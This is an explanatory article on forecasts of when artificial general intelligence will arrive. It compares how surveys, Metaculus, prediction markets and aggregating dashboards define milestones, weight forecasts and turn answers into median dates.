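# Opinion on when artificial general intelligence will arrive, and how it responds to news about AI capabilities

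## What AGI forecasts measure

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) commonly means AI that matches or exceeds people across most cognitive work. Surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, prediction markets and opinion polls all produce estimates of when it will arrive, which people in the field call timelines. Journalists quote them as a gauge of expert mood, and policy analysts use them to judge how long governments have to prepare. A timeline usually appears in print as a single year, most often a median, which is the date by which a forecaster thinks AGI is as likely as not to have arrived.

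Two forecasts from 2026 differ by 23 years, partly because the forecasters disagree and partly because they put dates on different events. *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (Forecasting Research Institute, 2026) reports that experts on the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) gave a median of 2050 for AGI in April and May. LEAP is a repeated survey of specialists, skilled forecasters and the public. In November, the AI Futures Project, a small group that models AI progress, published *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), which forecast that a "superhuman AI researcher" would probably arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slowed down.

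### The milestones

AGI is less a single threshold than a family of related ones, as Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, explain in a review for the research organization RAND. Five milestones come up again and again in the forecasts. On a literal reading of their definitions, they run roughly as follows from least to most demanding:

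- A superhuman AI researcher (SAR) can do all the work of AI research and development. A company that had one would rather keep the AI and dismiss its human researchers than have the world's best human team and no AI.
- AGI, in LEAP's wording, is a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional in every mainly non-physical occupation, on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in that job. Running it may cost at most five times as much as the equivalent human labor.
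- Top-expert-dominating AI (TED-AI) is at least as good as the top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks.
- Full automation of labor (FAOL) is the point at which machines could carry out every occupation, manual ones included, better and more cheaply than human workers.
- High-level machine intelligence (HLMI) exists when unaided machines can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

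The last two definitions come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI), described in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024). Occupations consist largely of tasks, so machines that could do every task could presumably do every occupation, and HLMI should arrive no earlier than FAOL. But the researchers surveyed put HLMI at 2047 and FAOL at 2116.

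Forecasts for two nearly equivalent descriptions of the same achievement differed by 69 years, three times the gap between LEAP's experts and the AI Futures Project, and Grace and colleagues do not know why. The respondents who got the FAOL question had first thought about particular jobs, such as surgeon and truck driver, which may have made full automation seem further away. Some may have thought of physical work only when the question mentioned occupations. Others may have estimated when the machines would be adopted, although the question told them to consider only feasibility. Sarma and colleagues make the same mistake when they describe FAOL as requiring economic deployment.

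Differences between the milestones do not explain the whole gap. Lifland and colleagues also gave a 35–65% chance that TED-AI will arrive before 2028. TED-AI has no cost limit, but it requires at least as much skill as LEAP's AGI. The two groups therefore remain about two decades apart even when their targets are roughly matched. Some of the remaining gap may reflect the six months between the forecasts, since the AI Futures Project based its revision mainly on a new estimate of how much AI was already speeding up research at Anthropic. The rest reflects disagreement about how AI progress works.

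Forecasters can also mean different stages of the same development. Sarma and colleagues distinguish between when a capability first exists, usually inside the company that built it, when it is deployed in ordinary products, and when it measurably changes the economy. When American factories switched to electricity, productivity gains trailed adoption by two to four decades. Software spreads faster, so the lag for AI could be much shorter. But a computer scientist who expects AGI by 2030 and an economist who expects no major effect on jobs until 2045 could both be right.

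LEAP adds a further complication by asking panelists to predict other people's opinions. Panelists gave the probability that more than half of the panel would agree, before 2100, that AGI exists, and the median answer was 80%. They then gave the year they expected this to happen if it happened at all. The median answer was 2050, with quartiles of 2039 and 2065. Someone who held these views would put a 40% chance on agreement by 2050 (80% of one half) and 60% by 2065 (80% of three quarters), so their median without that condition would fall in the late 2050s.

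People may also not agree that AGI has arrived until well after it has. The philosopher Toby Ord (2026), in *Broad timelines*, compares AGI to a cloud on a mountainside, which hikers can see clearly from the valley but whose edge they cannot find once the mist starts to thicken around them. He notes that a piece in *Nature* in February 2026 already argued that existing systems count as AGI. Predicting what a panel will say can also differ from predicting what will happen. In another part of LEAP, forecasters estimated what percentage of panelists in 2030 would choose "rapid" to describe AI progress. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, points out that this percentage is not the probability of rapid progress. A forecaster who was sure that progress would be moderate, but also sure that a third of the panel would call it rapid,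 should answer 33%.

### Timing, confidence and attitude

People who discuss "sentiment" on AGI tend to conflate when someone expects it to arrive, how confident they are in that expectation, and their attitude toward it, such as hope, worry or a wish to slow down. Each of these can change without the others.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the AI Futures Project's scenario *AI 2027*, moved his median for AGI from 2028 in April 2025 to December 2030 in January 2026. His confidence and attitude hardly changed over those nine months. The AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026) reports that the group was still highly uncertain about the year and still thought that the world should prepare for AGI to come soon. *The Guardian* nevertheless ran the headline "Leading AI expert delays timeline for its possible destruction of humanity", and several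 outlets made the change look larger than it was by comparing the old scenario's 2027, which had been the single most likely year, with a newer figure of a different kind, such as a median.

A median also reveals little about a forecaster's confidence, as Kokotajlo's forecast from early 2026 shows. Ord reports that Kokotajlo's most likely year for TED-AI was 2028, that he gave only a 27% chance of its arriving by then, and that his median was 2030. His 80% interval (which excludes the earliest and latest tenths of his probability) ran from 2027 to some time after 2050. A newspaper would print the same year for a forecaster with the same median and an interval of 2029 to 2032, even though that forecaster would be claiming far more certainty.

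Attitudes toward AI have to be measured with separate questions. In LEAP's spring survey, 57.5% of the experts expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over 20 years, compared with 42.0% of the public. Even a direct question about attitude can make opinion look simpler than it is. In Grace and colleagues' survey, 68.3% of researchers thought good outcomes from superhuman AI were more likely than bad ones, but nearly half of that group still gave at least a 5% chance to an outcome as bad as human extinction.

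The three are not fully independent. In November 2026, Lifland and colleagues called for an industry-wide pause and explicitly tied its urgency to the prospect of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. The change in timing strengthened their wish to slow down, but someone who looks forward to AGI could accept the same date and want to go faster.

### How a median comes out of a distribution

A careful forecaster spreads 100 percentage points of probability over the possible dates. The table shows an invented forecaster doing this in the spring and autumn of one year.

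| AGI arrives in | Spring | Running total | Autumn | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2027–2029 | 10% | 10% | 20% | 20% |
| 2030–2034 | 15% | 25% | 15% | 35% |
| 2035–2039 | 25% | 50% | 15% | 50% |
| 2040–2049 | 20% | 70% | 20% | 70% |
| 2050–2099 | 20% | 90% | 20% | 90% |
| 2100 or later, or never | 10% | 100% | 10% | 100% |

The median is the point at which the probabilities, added from the top, reach 50%. In both seasons that is the end of 2039. Between spring and autumn, the chance of AGI before 2030 doubled from 10% to 20%. The extra ten points came from the late 2030s, which are also before the median, so the total at the end of 2039 did not change. A website that tracked only this person's median would miss this change, which a government planning for the next three years would want to know about.

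The first ten-point shift left the median unchanged, but another shift of the same size can move it by five years. Suppose that in winter the forecaster moves those ten points from 2027–2029 to after 2050. The running total at the end of 2039 drops to 40%. The 2040s hold only two points per year, so the total takes five more years to reach 50%, and the median moves to the end of 2044.

A median can move even without news. If 2029 ends without AGI, the spring forecaster has to drop the first row, which leaves 90 points on later dates. The new median is the date by which half of those points, 45, have accumulated. The years 2030 to 2039 supply 40 and the early 2040s supply the other five, so the median falls in the middle of 2042. That is two and a half years later than before, even if the forecaster hasn't changed their mind about anything.

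Real forecasts behave similarly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, began 2025 with a 25% chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029, and 50% by the start of 2033. By August he had lowered these to about 15% and 45%, he wrote in Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025). The 2029 figure had fallen by two fifths and the 2033 figure by only a tenth. In the spring of 2026 he raised the 2029 figure to a little under 30%, in Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* (2026). He added that his numbers were not very stable, because he had moved a moderate amount toward longer timelines in the previous week just from thinking about it a bit more. Some of the change in any one person's forecasts presumably comes from this kind of further thought.

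Most forecasts of AGI have a long tail on the late side. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), Eli Lifland gave full automation of coding a 10% chance of happening by mid-2027, a 50% chance by mid-2032 and a 90% chance by 2085. The 90% date is more than fifty years after the 50% date, which is five years after the 10% date.

Surveys combine individual forecasts into a group forecast in different ways. Grace and colleagues asked each researcher for three pairs of years and probabilities, fitted a smooth curve through them, averaged the researchers' curves, and took the year at which the average crossed 50%. The Forecasting Research Institute reports the median expert's answer. The two methods can give different years for the same set of opinions, because the shape of the tail of every respondent's curve affects the average, while the median doesn't change however far out the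 extreme answers lie.

### Whose forecasts, and what moves them

Five groups supply most of the published forecasts. AI researchers know the technology directly, though Sarma and colleagues note that they have no track record of predicting AGI in particular. Superforecasters have made unusually accurate predictions in scored tournaments, mostly on geopolitical questions that resolve within a few years. However, Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, found that they had underestimated the previous 18 months of AI progress more than AI experts had. Users of platforms such as Metaculus enter forecasts that the site combines into a running estimate, and they can revise them on the day a new model comes out. Traders on prediction markets buy and sell contracts that pay out if an event happens, so the price is a rough probability, but a contract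 on a distant date ties up their money for years. Members of the public give their views in polls, and most have had little reason to think about the question before.

One explanation for changes in these groups' forecasts is that forecasters respond to evidence, revising when they learn something about what AI can do or how fast it is improving. A rival explanation is that they respond to the attention AI is getting. They may revise when it is in the headlines and their colleagues are excited or disappointed, whether or not anyone has learned much about the technology.

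In *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, the podcast host Rob Wiblin (2026) also asks whether that year's rush toward earlier dates was a response to new findings or another round of self-reinforcing hype. He thinks the mood about AI has swung since 2021 "somewhat independently of the underlying technical reality". One of his examples is the programmer Andrej Karpathy, who in October 2025 dismissed AI agents as slop that would need another decade of work, and two months later wrote that he had never felt so far behind as a programmer. New coding agents had come out in between, so he had something to react to. But his later remark, as Wiblin quotes it, describes his experience with a tool and gives no date for AGI, so it should not be counted as a shortened timeline.

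If evidence drives the forecasts, they should change when measured capabilities improve, even if few people are talking about the improvement. The changes should last until new evidence appears, and the revised forecasts should be more accurate than the ones they replaced. If attention drives the forecasts, they should follow the volume of coverage, change more in response to famous products than to obscure results of equal weight, and return toward their earlier values once the excitement passes. Both may well contribute, and the mix could differ from group to group.

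It is hard to tell from a single episode whether forecasts are responding to evidence or to public attention. Wiblin recalls that when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, the public saw it as a flop, although it was right on the existing trend in capabilities. Greenblatt lengthened his timeline that same month, but not because of the public's disappointment. He had thought it quite plausible that 2025 would bring a jump well above the trend, and by August it had not. A forecaster who has given some probability to such a jump should move to a later date when progress only keeps to the trend. A stronger sign that forecasts follow attention would be a median that falls by several years after a much-publicized launch and climbs back within weeks, with no new measurement of AI ability in between.

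## Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Surveys come out months apart, so they would miss a median forecast that jumps after an AI launch and drifts back within weeks. Forecasting platforms and prediction markets can show such changes because people update them from day to day. Metaculus, founded by the physicist Anthony Aguirre and the astrophysicist Greg Laughlin, is the platform that analysts quote most on AGI. It has run two AGI questions since 2020.

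### From one person's curve to a community date

Anyone can sign up and forecast, as Metaculus' *Less Noise, More Truth* explains. On a question about a date, the user moves sliders to shape a curve that spreads probability over the years, and can add up to five humps for a complicated view. Someone who thinks AGI may never come can push part of the curve past the question's last date. Metaculus then builds its community prediction in four steps:

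1. It keeps only the latest forecast from each person and, by default, leaves out bots.
2. It numbers those forecasts from oldest to newest, so the oldest is number 1.
3. It gives forecast number *n* a weight proportional to e^√n.
4. It merges the weighted curves into a single distribution. The median of that distribution is the date at the top of the page.

These weights rise very steeply from the oldest forecast to the newest. About 1,900 people have forecast on the harder of the two AGI questions. If all their forecasts still stand, the newest 60 or so carry half the total weight, and the oldest 950 together carry about two millionths of the total. A forecaster's record doesn't affect the weight. Metaculus used to publish a second estimate that gave more weight to users with better records, but retired it in November 2024.

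Forecasts that people enter and never update therefore distort the aggregate less than one might expect, as long as other people keep forecasting. But the formula weights forecasts by their order, not their age, so if nobody forecasts for a year, last year's newest forecasts keep all their weight. Metaculus acknowledged in *Now You Can Reaffirm Your Predictions* that some forecasts "grow stale", and it now withdraws a forecast automatically once 10% of the question's lifetime has passed, unless the user renews it. On a one-year question that takes about five weeks. The AGI questions run for about 180 years, so a forecast entered in December 2026 would stand until 2044.

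The community date can also move when nobody has changed their mind. In an example from Metaculus's help pages, Alex forecasts 80%, Bailey 60% and Cedar 20%, and the community prediction is 60%. When Bailey withdraws, it drops to 50%. The "reaffirm" button can have a similar effect on a question with more forecasters, because pressing it re-enters a user's old forecast as a new one, making it the most recent.

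This weighting makes it harder to tell whether a forecast moved because of new evidence or because more people were paying attention. If a famous launch brings 60 new people to the AGI question, their forecasts will together carry about as much weight as all the earlier ones. The date could move by years even if no earlier forecaster revised, and the change would partly reflect who joined that week. Newcomers can move smaller questions even more easily. In July 2026, a Metaculus question on world GDP per capita five years after AGI had 17 forecasters, and on a question of that size the newest four hold about half the weight.

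Metaculus hides the community prediction when a question opens, to keep the first few forecasts from biasing the rest, but on the AGI questions it seems to have revealed the prediction after two days. Newcomers can see the group's answer before they give their own, so the 1,900 forecasts are not all independent.

### What forecasters stand to gain

Metaculus awards points for accuracy, using a rule meant to reward honest forecasts. *Scores FAQ* explains the rule with the example of a fair die. If a forecaster's score were simply the probability they had given to the actual outcome, someone asked about rolling a six would do better on average by answering 5% than by answering the true 17%. Metaculus instead uses the natural logarithm of that probability, which makes 17% the best answer. For questions about dates, it replaces the probability with the height of the forecaster's probability curve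 at the date the event happened. The site then compares the result with a guess that spreads probability evenly (the Baseline score) or with everyone else's forecasts (the Peer score).

Metaculus's scoring rule gives users no reason to lie about when they expect AGI, but very little reason to work hard on their forecasts. It averages each score over the question's whole scheduled life and counts the time after an early answer as zero. Without that provision, users could game questions such as whether someone will land on the Moon by 2030 by forecasting "yes" confidently at first and backing off toward the deadline. The general AI question closes in December 2199. If a user entered the best possible forecast in December 2026, worth 183 Baseline points, and AGI arrived in April 2030, the forecast would have stood for 3.4 of the question's 179 years and would earn about three points. The median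 on resolved questions of this type is 14.

People presumably keep updating their AGI forecasts because the subject interests them, which is a reason to expect the newest forecasts to come from those who follow AI news closely.

### What the two questions require

The harder question has its own definition of AGI. Barnett (2020), in *When will the first general AI system be devised*, asked when developers would announce a single system that meets four conditions. The position on each in late 2026 is roughly as follows:

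- The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges, who can exchange text, images and audio with it, try hard to unmask it. Language models have fooled judges in short text chats, but those tests are too easy to count.
- It must average at least 90% on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects, with at least 75% in every subject. Leading models reached the average in 2024. The minimum for each subject is more awkward, because reviewers have found many faulty questions and answers, notably in virology, and a system could lose marks there by being right.
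- It must solve at least 90% of the interview-level programming problems in a benchmark called APPS on its first attempt. Current coding agents handle much harder work, so they almost certainly have the skill, but developers rarely publish scores on this old test.
- Given suitable robot hardware and the printed instructions, it must assemble a detailed 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or do something equivalent. One successful demonstration is enough.

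In early December 2026 Metaculus was still showing an estimate for the question, so its administrators had not accepted any system as meeting all four conditions. AI systems have met the knowledge and coding conditions in substance, though not formally. The question remains open because of the Turing test and the model car, which is the only condition that requires a robot.

A system must meet every condition to satisfy the definition, so one slow condition can hold back the date. A hypothetical forecaster might put the chance of success by the end of 2028 at 95% for the exam, 95% for the programming, 80% for the Turing test and 30% for the car. The chance of all four cannot be more than 30%, and it is about 22% if the conditions are independent. If the forecaster raises the Turing test to 95% after seeing an impressive new chatbot, the combined chance rises only to about 26%. The headline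 date would therefore barely move after what the forecaster considers a big advance, while a good video of a robot building a kit could move it a long way.

Other Metaculus questions suggest that the general AI question's conditions do make its forecast date later. At the end of October 2025, the median date for a weaker form of AGI was October 2027. A separate question put superintelligence 32.8 months after weak AGI, which would be the summer of 2030. The median for general AI was June 2033. Together, these forecasts imply that superintelligence would arrive three years before a system that can chat for two hours and build a model car. Medians from separate questions cannot strictly be added together, and only 332 people had answered the superintelligence question, against about 1,800 for general AI. Still, a gap that large is hard to explain unless many forecasters treat the general AI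 question as partly about robotics or about when someone will run the tests.

The weaker question has a similar problem. *When will the first weakly general AI system be devised* (Anthony, 2020), which came seven months before Barnett's question, set easier conditions and did not require a robot: a simpler Turing test, 90% on a set of pronoun puzzles, a good score on the mathematics section of the SAT, and mastery of the 1980s Atari game *Montezuma's Revenge* within 100 hours of play. Leading models can easily do the mathematics, but the rules require a system to have trained on fewer than ten SAT papers, and a model trained on much of the web has probably seen more. Companies also have little reason to demonstrate a general-purpose model playing *Montezuma's Revenge*, since few customers would care.

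Sarma and colleagues think that the need for checkable criteria makes platform dates earlier than survey dates, since a narrow target is easier to hit than a broad one. That seems right for comparisons with HLMI, which covers every task. Compared with a definition limited to mental work, such as LEAP's, the criteria could make platform dates either earlier or later, because Metaculus requires far less economic usefulness than LEAP does but also requires a robot.

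Administrators also have little room to repair the wording. Metaculus treats resolution criteria like a legal contract and discourages changes to a question once people have forecast on it. If the criteria turn out not to fit what happened, it can annul the question, and nobody is scored. It had to abandon a question about when a fusion reactor would reach "ignition" because physicists use that word in several ways. The AGI questions also use the phrase "publicly announced", but a company could have a qualifying system for months before it tells anyone.

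### The dates since 2020

For the general AI question, Sarma and colleagues give a median of about 2070 in 2020 and about 2033 in early 2026. Longterm Wiki's *Metaculus Question* supports the later figure with a copy of the Metaculus page from 26 February 2026, which shows April 2033. Readings from between 2020 and early 2026, and from since then, suggest a rather different path than these two figures alone.

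| When | Median for general AI |
|---|---|
| 2020 | about 2070 |
| February 2025 | 4 April 2030 |
| Mid-October 2025 | October 2033 |
| End of October 2025 | June 2033 |
| 26 February 2026 | April 2033 |
| 15 March 2026 | September 2032 |
| Early December 2026 | 15 April 2030 |

The Metaculus forecast date moved earlier by about 40 years, then later by three and a half, and then returned almost exactly to where it had been. The dates forecast in February 2025 and December 2026 differ by only 11 days, so comparing just those two would hide the movement in between. Sarma and colleagues say in a footnote that Metaculus-style estimates had shrunk to five years from 2025. That matches the February 2025 forecast but not the October one, so a writer can quote two correct Metaculus figures that are three years apart.

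Opinion can change even when the median date stays the same, because forecasters must rule out dates that have already passed. In February 2025, Metaculus users gave a 25% chance that general AI would arrive before 10 October 2026, and a 75% chance that it would arrive before April 2038. It did not arrive by October 2026. Removing the 25% assigned to dates that have passed moves the median to the 62.5% mark on the old curve, around 2033 or 2034. The actual median in December 2026 was about four years earlier, so forecasters had come to expect general AI considerably sooner than the 2025 forecast implied.

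The same arithmetic explains part of the shift in 2025. If, say, ten of those first 25 points covered the eight months to October 2025, removing them would have pushed the median back by about a year and a half. The median actually moved back three and a half years, so forecasters had become more cautious, but perhaps half of the shift came from the passage of time alone.

The group also became less certain about the date. In February 2025 the middle half of the distribution spanned eleven and a half years. By the end of October it spanned nearly seventeen, from October 2028 to June 2045, because the 25th percentile had moved two years later and the 75th percentile seven years later.

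The forecast date for the weakly general question also receded during 2025, moving in less than five months by more than eight. Metaculus showed 7 February 2027 in June, 16 April 2027 in September and 17 October 2027 by the end of October. The question's author had begun by noting how little experts agreed. One earlier survey had a middle range running from 2040 to well past 2100, and Metaculus wanted to "tighten these probability intervals considerably". The forecast was narrower by September 2025, when its middle half ran from January 2026 to May 2030, but it was for a much smaller achievement than the one in the surveys.

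### Betting on AGI

A prediction market uses a price instead of the weighting formula. Traders use real money on Kalshi, an American exchange, and Polymarket, which runs on cryptocurrency. A typical contract pays $1 if the event happens, so a price of 40 cents can be read as a 40% chance. Manifold works in much the same way, but with a play currency called mana.

Real-money exchanges need events whose outcomes can't be disputed, and AGI is a poor candidate. Kalshi and Polymarket have instead listed contracts on whether OpenAI will announce by a given date that it has achieved AGI. The prices of these contracts depend on the company's legal and marketing decisions as well as its engineering. On a similar question in October 2025, Metaculus users gave a 1% chance that any major lab would claim AGI during that year, which was not an estimate of the chance that AGI existed.

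Looser wording creates a different problem, which is uncertainty about how a question will be resolved. Manifold's *Will we reach "weak AGI" by the end of 2025?* linked to the Metaculus question, but was to resolve to yes if "industry experts" agreed that someone had achieved it. One trader bet against it because of the Atari game and the requirement for a unified system. Another declined to bet because they considered industry experts biased. The market stood at 29% at one point, a figure that combined at least two guesses, one about the technology and one about how the person running the market would rule.

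Two platforms can give different dates even with identical criteria. Manifold's *When will the first general AI system be devised* copies Barnett's conditions, and its expected date in April 2026 was 2036. In March 2026, Longterm Wiki recorded a Metaculus date of September 2032. Part of the difference comes from Manifold's use of the expected date, an average that a long tail of late dates pulls later than a median. The Manifold market also had only 23 traders, which may account for some of the difference.

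In a market that thin, one determined person can set the price. Sarma and colleagues warn that people with money in AI companies could find it worthwhile to move an AGI price to influence how people talk about timelines, and that a well-funded trader could do so cheaply where few others are trading. In a busy market, someone who pushed a price away from the evidence would lose money to better-informed traders, who would soon push it back.

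Forecasting platforms can also be manipulated. Manifold ran a market on events in 2026 in which one option was that Metaculus would "predict AGI before 2030". In early December, the Metaculus median was three and a half months past that cutoff. A trader who held the option could have opened a Metaculus account and entered an early date. Nothing suggests that anyone did, but a few dozen new forecasts would probably have been enough to move the median before 2030, and Metaculus' scoring rule would have penalized them very little.

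### Why a price can differ from a belief

A contract on a distant date ties up the buyer's money. Suppose a trader thinks there is a 40% chance that a contract will pay $1 in four years, and could earn 5% a year elsewhere. The expected payout is 40 cents, but a payment four years away has to be divided by 1.05 four times over:

0.40 ÷ 1.05⁴ = 0.40 ÷ 1.2155 ≈ 0.33

The trader should pay no more than about 33 cents, and reading that price as a probability would understate the trader's belief by seven percentage points.

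But bets against the event have the same problem. For a trader who believes the event has a 40% chance of happening, a bet against it has a 60% chance of paying $1 and is worth about 49 cents today. The two sides of a contract have to put up $1 between them, so the trader will bet against the event only if those betting for it pay at least 51 cents. At any price from 33 to 51 cents, the trader does best to leave the money in the bank, so the price can move within that 18-cent range without giving the trader a reason to correct it.

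The effect is lopsided for unlikely events. A trader who puts the chance at 5% should buy only below about 4 cents and bet against it only at about 22 cents or more. A few enthusiasts can therefore keep the price of an unlikely outcome at 15 cents for years, even while most informed people think it absurd. This makes small probabilities of early AGI look larger than traders believe they are, the opposite of the effect in the first example. Exchanges can narrow the gap by paying interest on money held in open positions, which Kalshi began to do in 2024.

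Traders can sell a contract before it settles. This makes people more willing to trade contracts on distant events, but it also means the price can reflect expectations about other traders as well as about AGI. Someone who buys on the day of a big product launch may have no view on AGI and only expect others to pay more next week. When a contract will not settle for years, bets on other people's excitement can dominate the price for a long time before evidence about AGI corrects it.

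A bet that AGI will arrive pays out only after it does, when the winner might be much richer anyway, money might matter less, or something might have gone badly wrong. A trader could therefore expect AGI by 2030 and still see little point in winning the bet.

### Dashboards that combine the sources

Because each source has its own faults, several people have tried combining them. The simplest approach is to show the forecasts side by side. FutureSearch's *How long until AI automates all cognitive labor?* charts Metaculus alongside about 15 named researchers and forecasters, using a rough shared definition in which AI does most purely mental work better, faster and more cheaply than people. Its author admits that the definition fits some of the forecasts only loosely. Metaculus is a clear example, because its question also requires the AI to assemble a model car.

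Other projects calculate a single combined date. Epoch AI, a research institute, took five judgment-based forecasts with these medians and weights:

| Forecast | Median | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts survey (2022) | 2059 | 0.08 |
| Metaculus | 2039 | 0.23 |
| Samotsvety, a team of skilled forecasters | 2043 | 0.40 |
| Ajeya Cotra, AI researcher | 2040 | 0.17 |
| Holden Karnofsky, writer on AI risk | 2060 | 0.12 |

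Epoch converted each forecast's probabilities into odds and took their weighted geometric average, which gave a combined median of 2045. A weighted arithmetic average of the five medians happens to give the same year, but with equal weights it would give 2048. The three-year difference comes from how much Epoch trusted each source, and reasonable people could choose other weights.

An average with fixed weights is at least comparable over time, but that comparability is lost when someone changes the sources or their weights. Suppose a dashboard averages three hypothetical sources, A, B and C, with medians of 2030, 2033 and 2036. Their forecasts stay the same in all the cases below.

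| What happens | Calculation | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Starting point | (2030 + 2033 + 2036) ÷ 3 | 2033 |
| The dashboard adds a survey with a median of 2045 | (2030 + 2033 + 2036 + 2045) ÷ 4 | 2036 |
| The dashboard instead doubles A's weight | (2030 + 2030 + 2033 + 2036) ÷ 4 | early 2032 |
| The dashboard instead drops A | (2033 + 2036) ÷ 2 | mid-2034 |

Adding one survey makes AGI appear three years further away. In the last row, A could be a question about a modest milestone, such as weakly general AI, that a new system has just met. The question then closes, its early date drops out, and the average moves a year and a half later even though AI has advanced. To find out whether opinion has moved, one has to compare the same sources, with the same weights, on both dates.

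Sources that rarely update cause a less obvious distortion. If a dashboard gives equal weight to a daily market price and a survey from 2023, half of the average cannot reflect anything that has happened since the survey. A four-year shift in the market then appears as a two-year shift in the average, which looks like a more moderate change in opinion but is due to the survey's age.

The sources also draw on one another, so their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks. In early December 2026, Metaculus's list of key factors for general AI included the AI Futures Project's November update, which forecast a superhuman AI researcher in 2027. A dashboard that averaged Metaculus with the AI Futures Project would have counted some of the same reasoning twice.

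## Surveys of AI researchers and expert panels

Metaculus and the prediction markets record the views of people who choose to forecast. To learn what AI researchers as a profession expect, the research project AI Impacts has run its Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI) four times since 2016. The paper on the first round was the 16th most discussed in the world in 2017, according to Grace's *FAQ*, a post answering criticisms of the survey's methods.

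### How ESPAI turns answers into a date

For the 2023 round, Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names from papers published in 2022 at six leading venues for AI research. They found email addresses for 92% of them, and 18,459 worked. They kept the description of the subject vague in the invitations so that people with strong views about the future of AI would be no more likely than others to accept. They offered $50 because payment had raised the response rate in an early trial. Within two weeks, 2,778 researchers had answered, or 15% of those reached.

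ESPAI's 15% response rate is normal for a survey of its size, but the other 85% could think differently. Grace and colleagues looked for signs of such a bias and found none that would change the results much. Sarma and colleagues also worry that people who work in AI may be unusually optimistic about it. The choice of sample can matter a great deal. In AI Digest's forecasting survey for 2025, about half of the respondents, who were people who follow the subject, expected high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) by 2030, according to Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* The researchers surveyed by ESPAI had said 2047.

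To keep the survey short, Grace and colleagues gave each person a random selection of the questions. They based the HLMI date on 1,714 people's answers and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) on 774. They asked a random half of respondents how many years it would take for the chance of a milestone to reach 10%, 50% and 90%, and asked the other half how likely the milestone was within certain numbers of years. Because the split was random, a large difference between the two halves' answers has to come from the question format.

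The difference was very large. In *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?*, Adamczewski (2024) reanalysed the raw answers and found these medians for HLMI:

| Asked for years until | Median answer | Asked for the chance within | Median answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| a 10% chance | 5 years | 10 years | 10% |
| a 50% chance | 20 years | 20 years | 30% |
| a 90% chance | 50 years | 40 years | 50% |

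Researchers who named a year typically thought high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) had an even chance of arriving within 20 years, while those who named a probability typically put that point 40 years away. When Grace and colleagues pooled each group's answers, the figures were 17 and 34 years. They don't know which format is more accurate, so they gave the two equal weight. Their widely cited estimate of 2047 therefore combines estimates of roughly 2040 and 2057.

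### Fitting and pooling

Grace and colleagues fitted a gamma distribution, a skewed curve with a long tail of late dates, to each respondent's three answers. It has only two adjustable numbers, so it can match two of a person's answers exactly but usually not all three. Adamczewski found that more than 15% of the fits were extremely poor. One respondent gave a 90% chance within 150 years, but the chance was 99.98% on the fitted curve.

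When Adamczewski replaced the gamma distribution with flexible curves that pass through all three points, the pooled forecast barely changed. This is probably because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small.

The method of pooling matters more. Suppose five invented researchers give these chances of full automation:

| By | A | B | C | D | E | Average | Median |
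|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2040 | 2% | 5% | 10% | 60% | 90% | 33% | 10% |
| 2080 | 10% | 40% | 90% | 99% | 100% | 68% | 90% |

For 2040, D and E pull the average far above the median. For 2080, A and B hold it well below. Adamczewski found the same pattern for each of the six milestones he plotted, so averaging (which Grace and colleagues used) makes the group look less certain than taking the median does. His recalculated dates show how much this affects the tails:

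| Question and pooling method | 20% chance | 50% chance | 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, average | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, average | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| Both questions together, median | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

His rerun gives 2110 for FAOL, compared with 2116 in the original paper. The year 2843 results from averaging and is not anyone's considered forecast. The average cannot reach 80% until most of the skeptics' curves have risen, and some rise extremely late. A few people answered "never", which the survey team entered as 100 million years.

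For either question alone, the average and the median give similar 50% dates, so the move from 2047 to 2073 in the table comes almost entirely from adding the FAOL answers. Adamczewski rates his confidence that the median is an improvement as "very low". He could not use the odds-based method behind Epoch AI's combined date because many researchers gave chances of exactly 0% or 100%, and multiplying odds lets a single such answer override all the others.

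Whatever the pooling method, few respondents hold views close to the pooled date. With the two questions combined, a quarter of respondents gave automation by 2048 less than a 1% chance, and another quarter gave it more than 60%. Answers for FAOL by 2080 or 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty. Researchers seem unaware of how much they disagree. When Grace and colleagues asked how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, 44% said "not much" and only 10% said "a lot". Neither years in the field nor citation counts had a significant effect on the HLMI forecasts, so the disagreement is not between veterans and newcomers.

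### The dates since 2016

| | 2016 | 2022 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Respondents | 352 | 738 | 2,778 |
| HLMI, 10% chance | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |

The median date for HLMI barely changed between 2016 and 2022, then moved 13 years earlier in the next fourteen months. The change from 2016 to 2022 looks larger when measured in years remaining until HLMI. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) gave the new date as 2059, before a small correction to the data, and described the timeline as about eight years shorter than in 2016, since HLMI had gone from 45 years away to 37. Six of those eight years were the time that had passed between the surveys, so the date itself had moved only about two years earlier.

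Unlike the medians, the 10% dates were slightly later in 2023 than in 2016. Researchers had therefore become more confident that HLMI would arrive by mid-century, but they did not think it would become a serious possibility any sooner.

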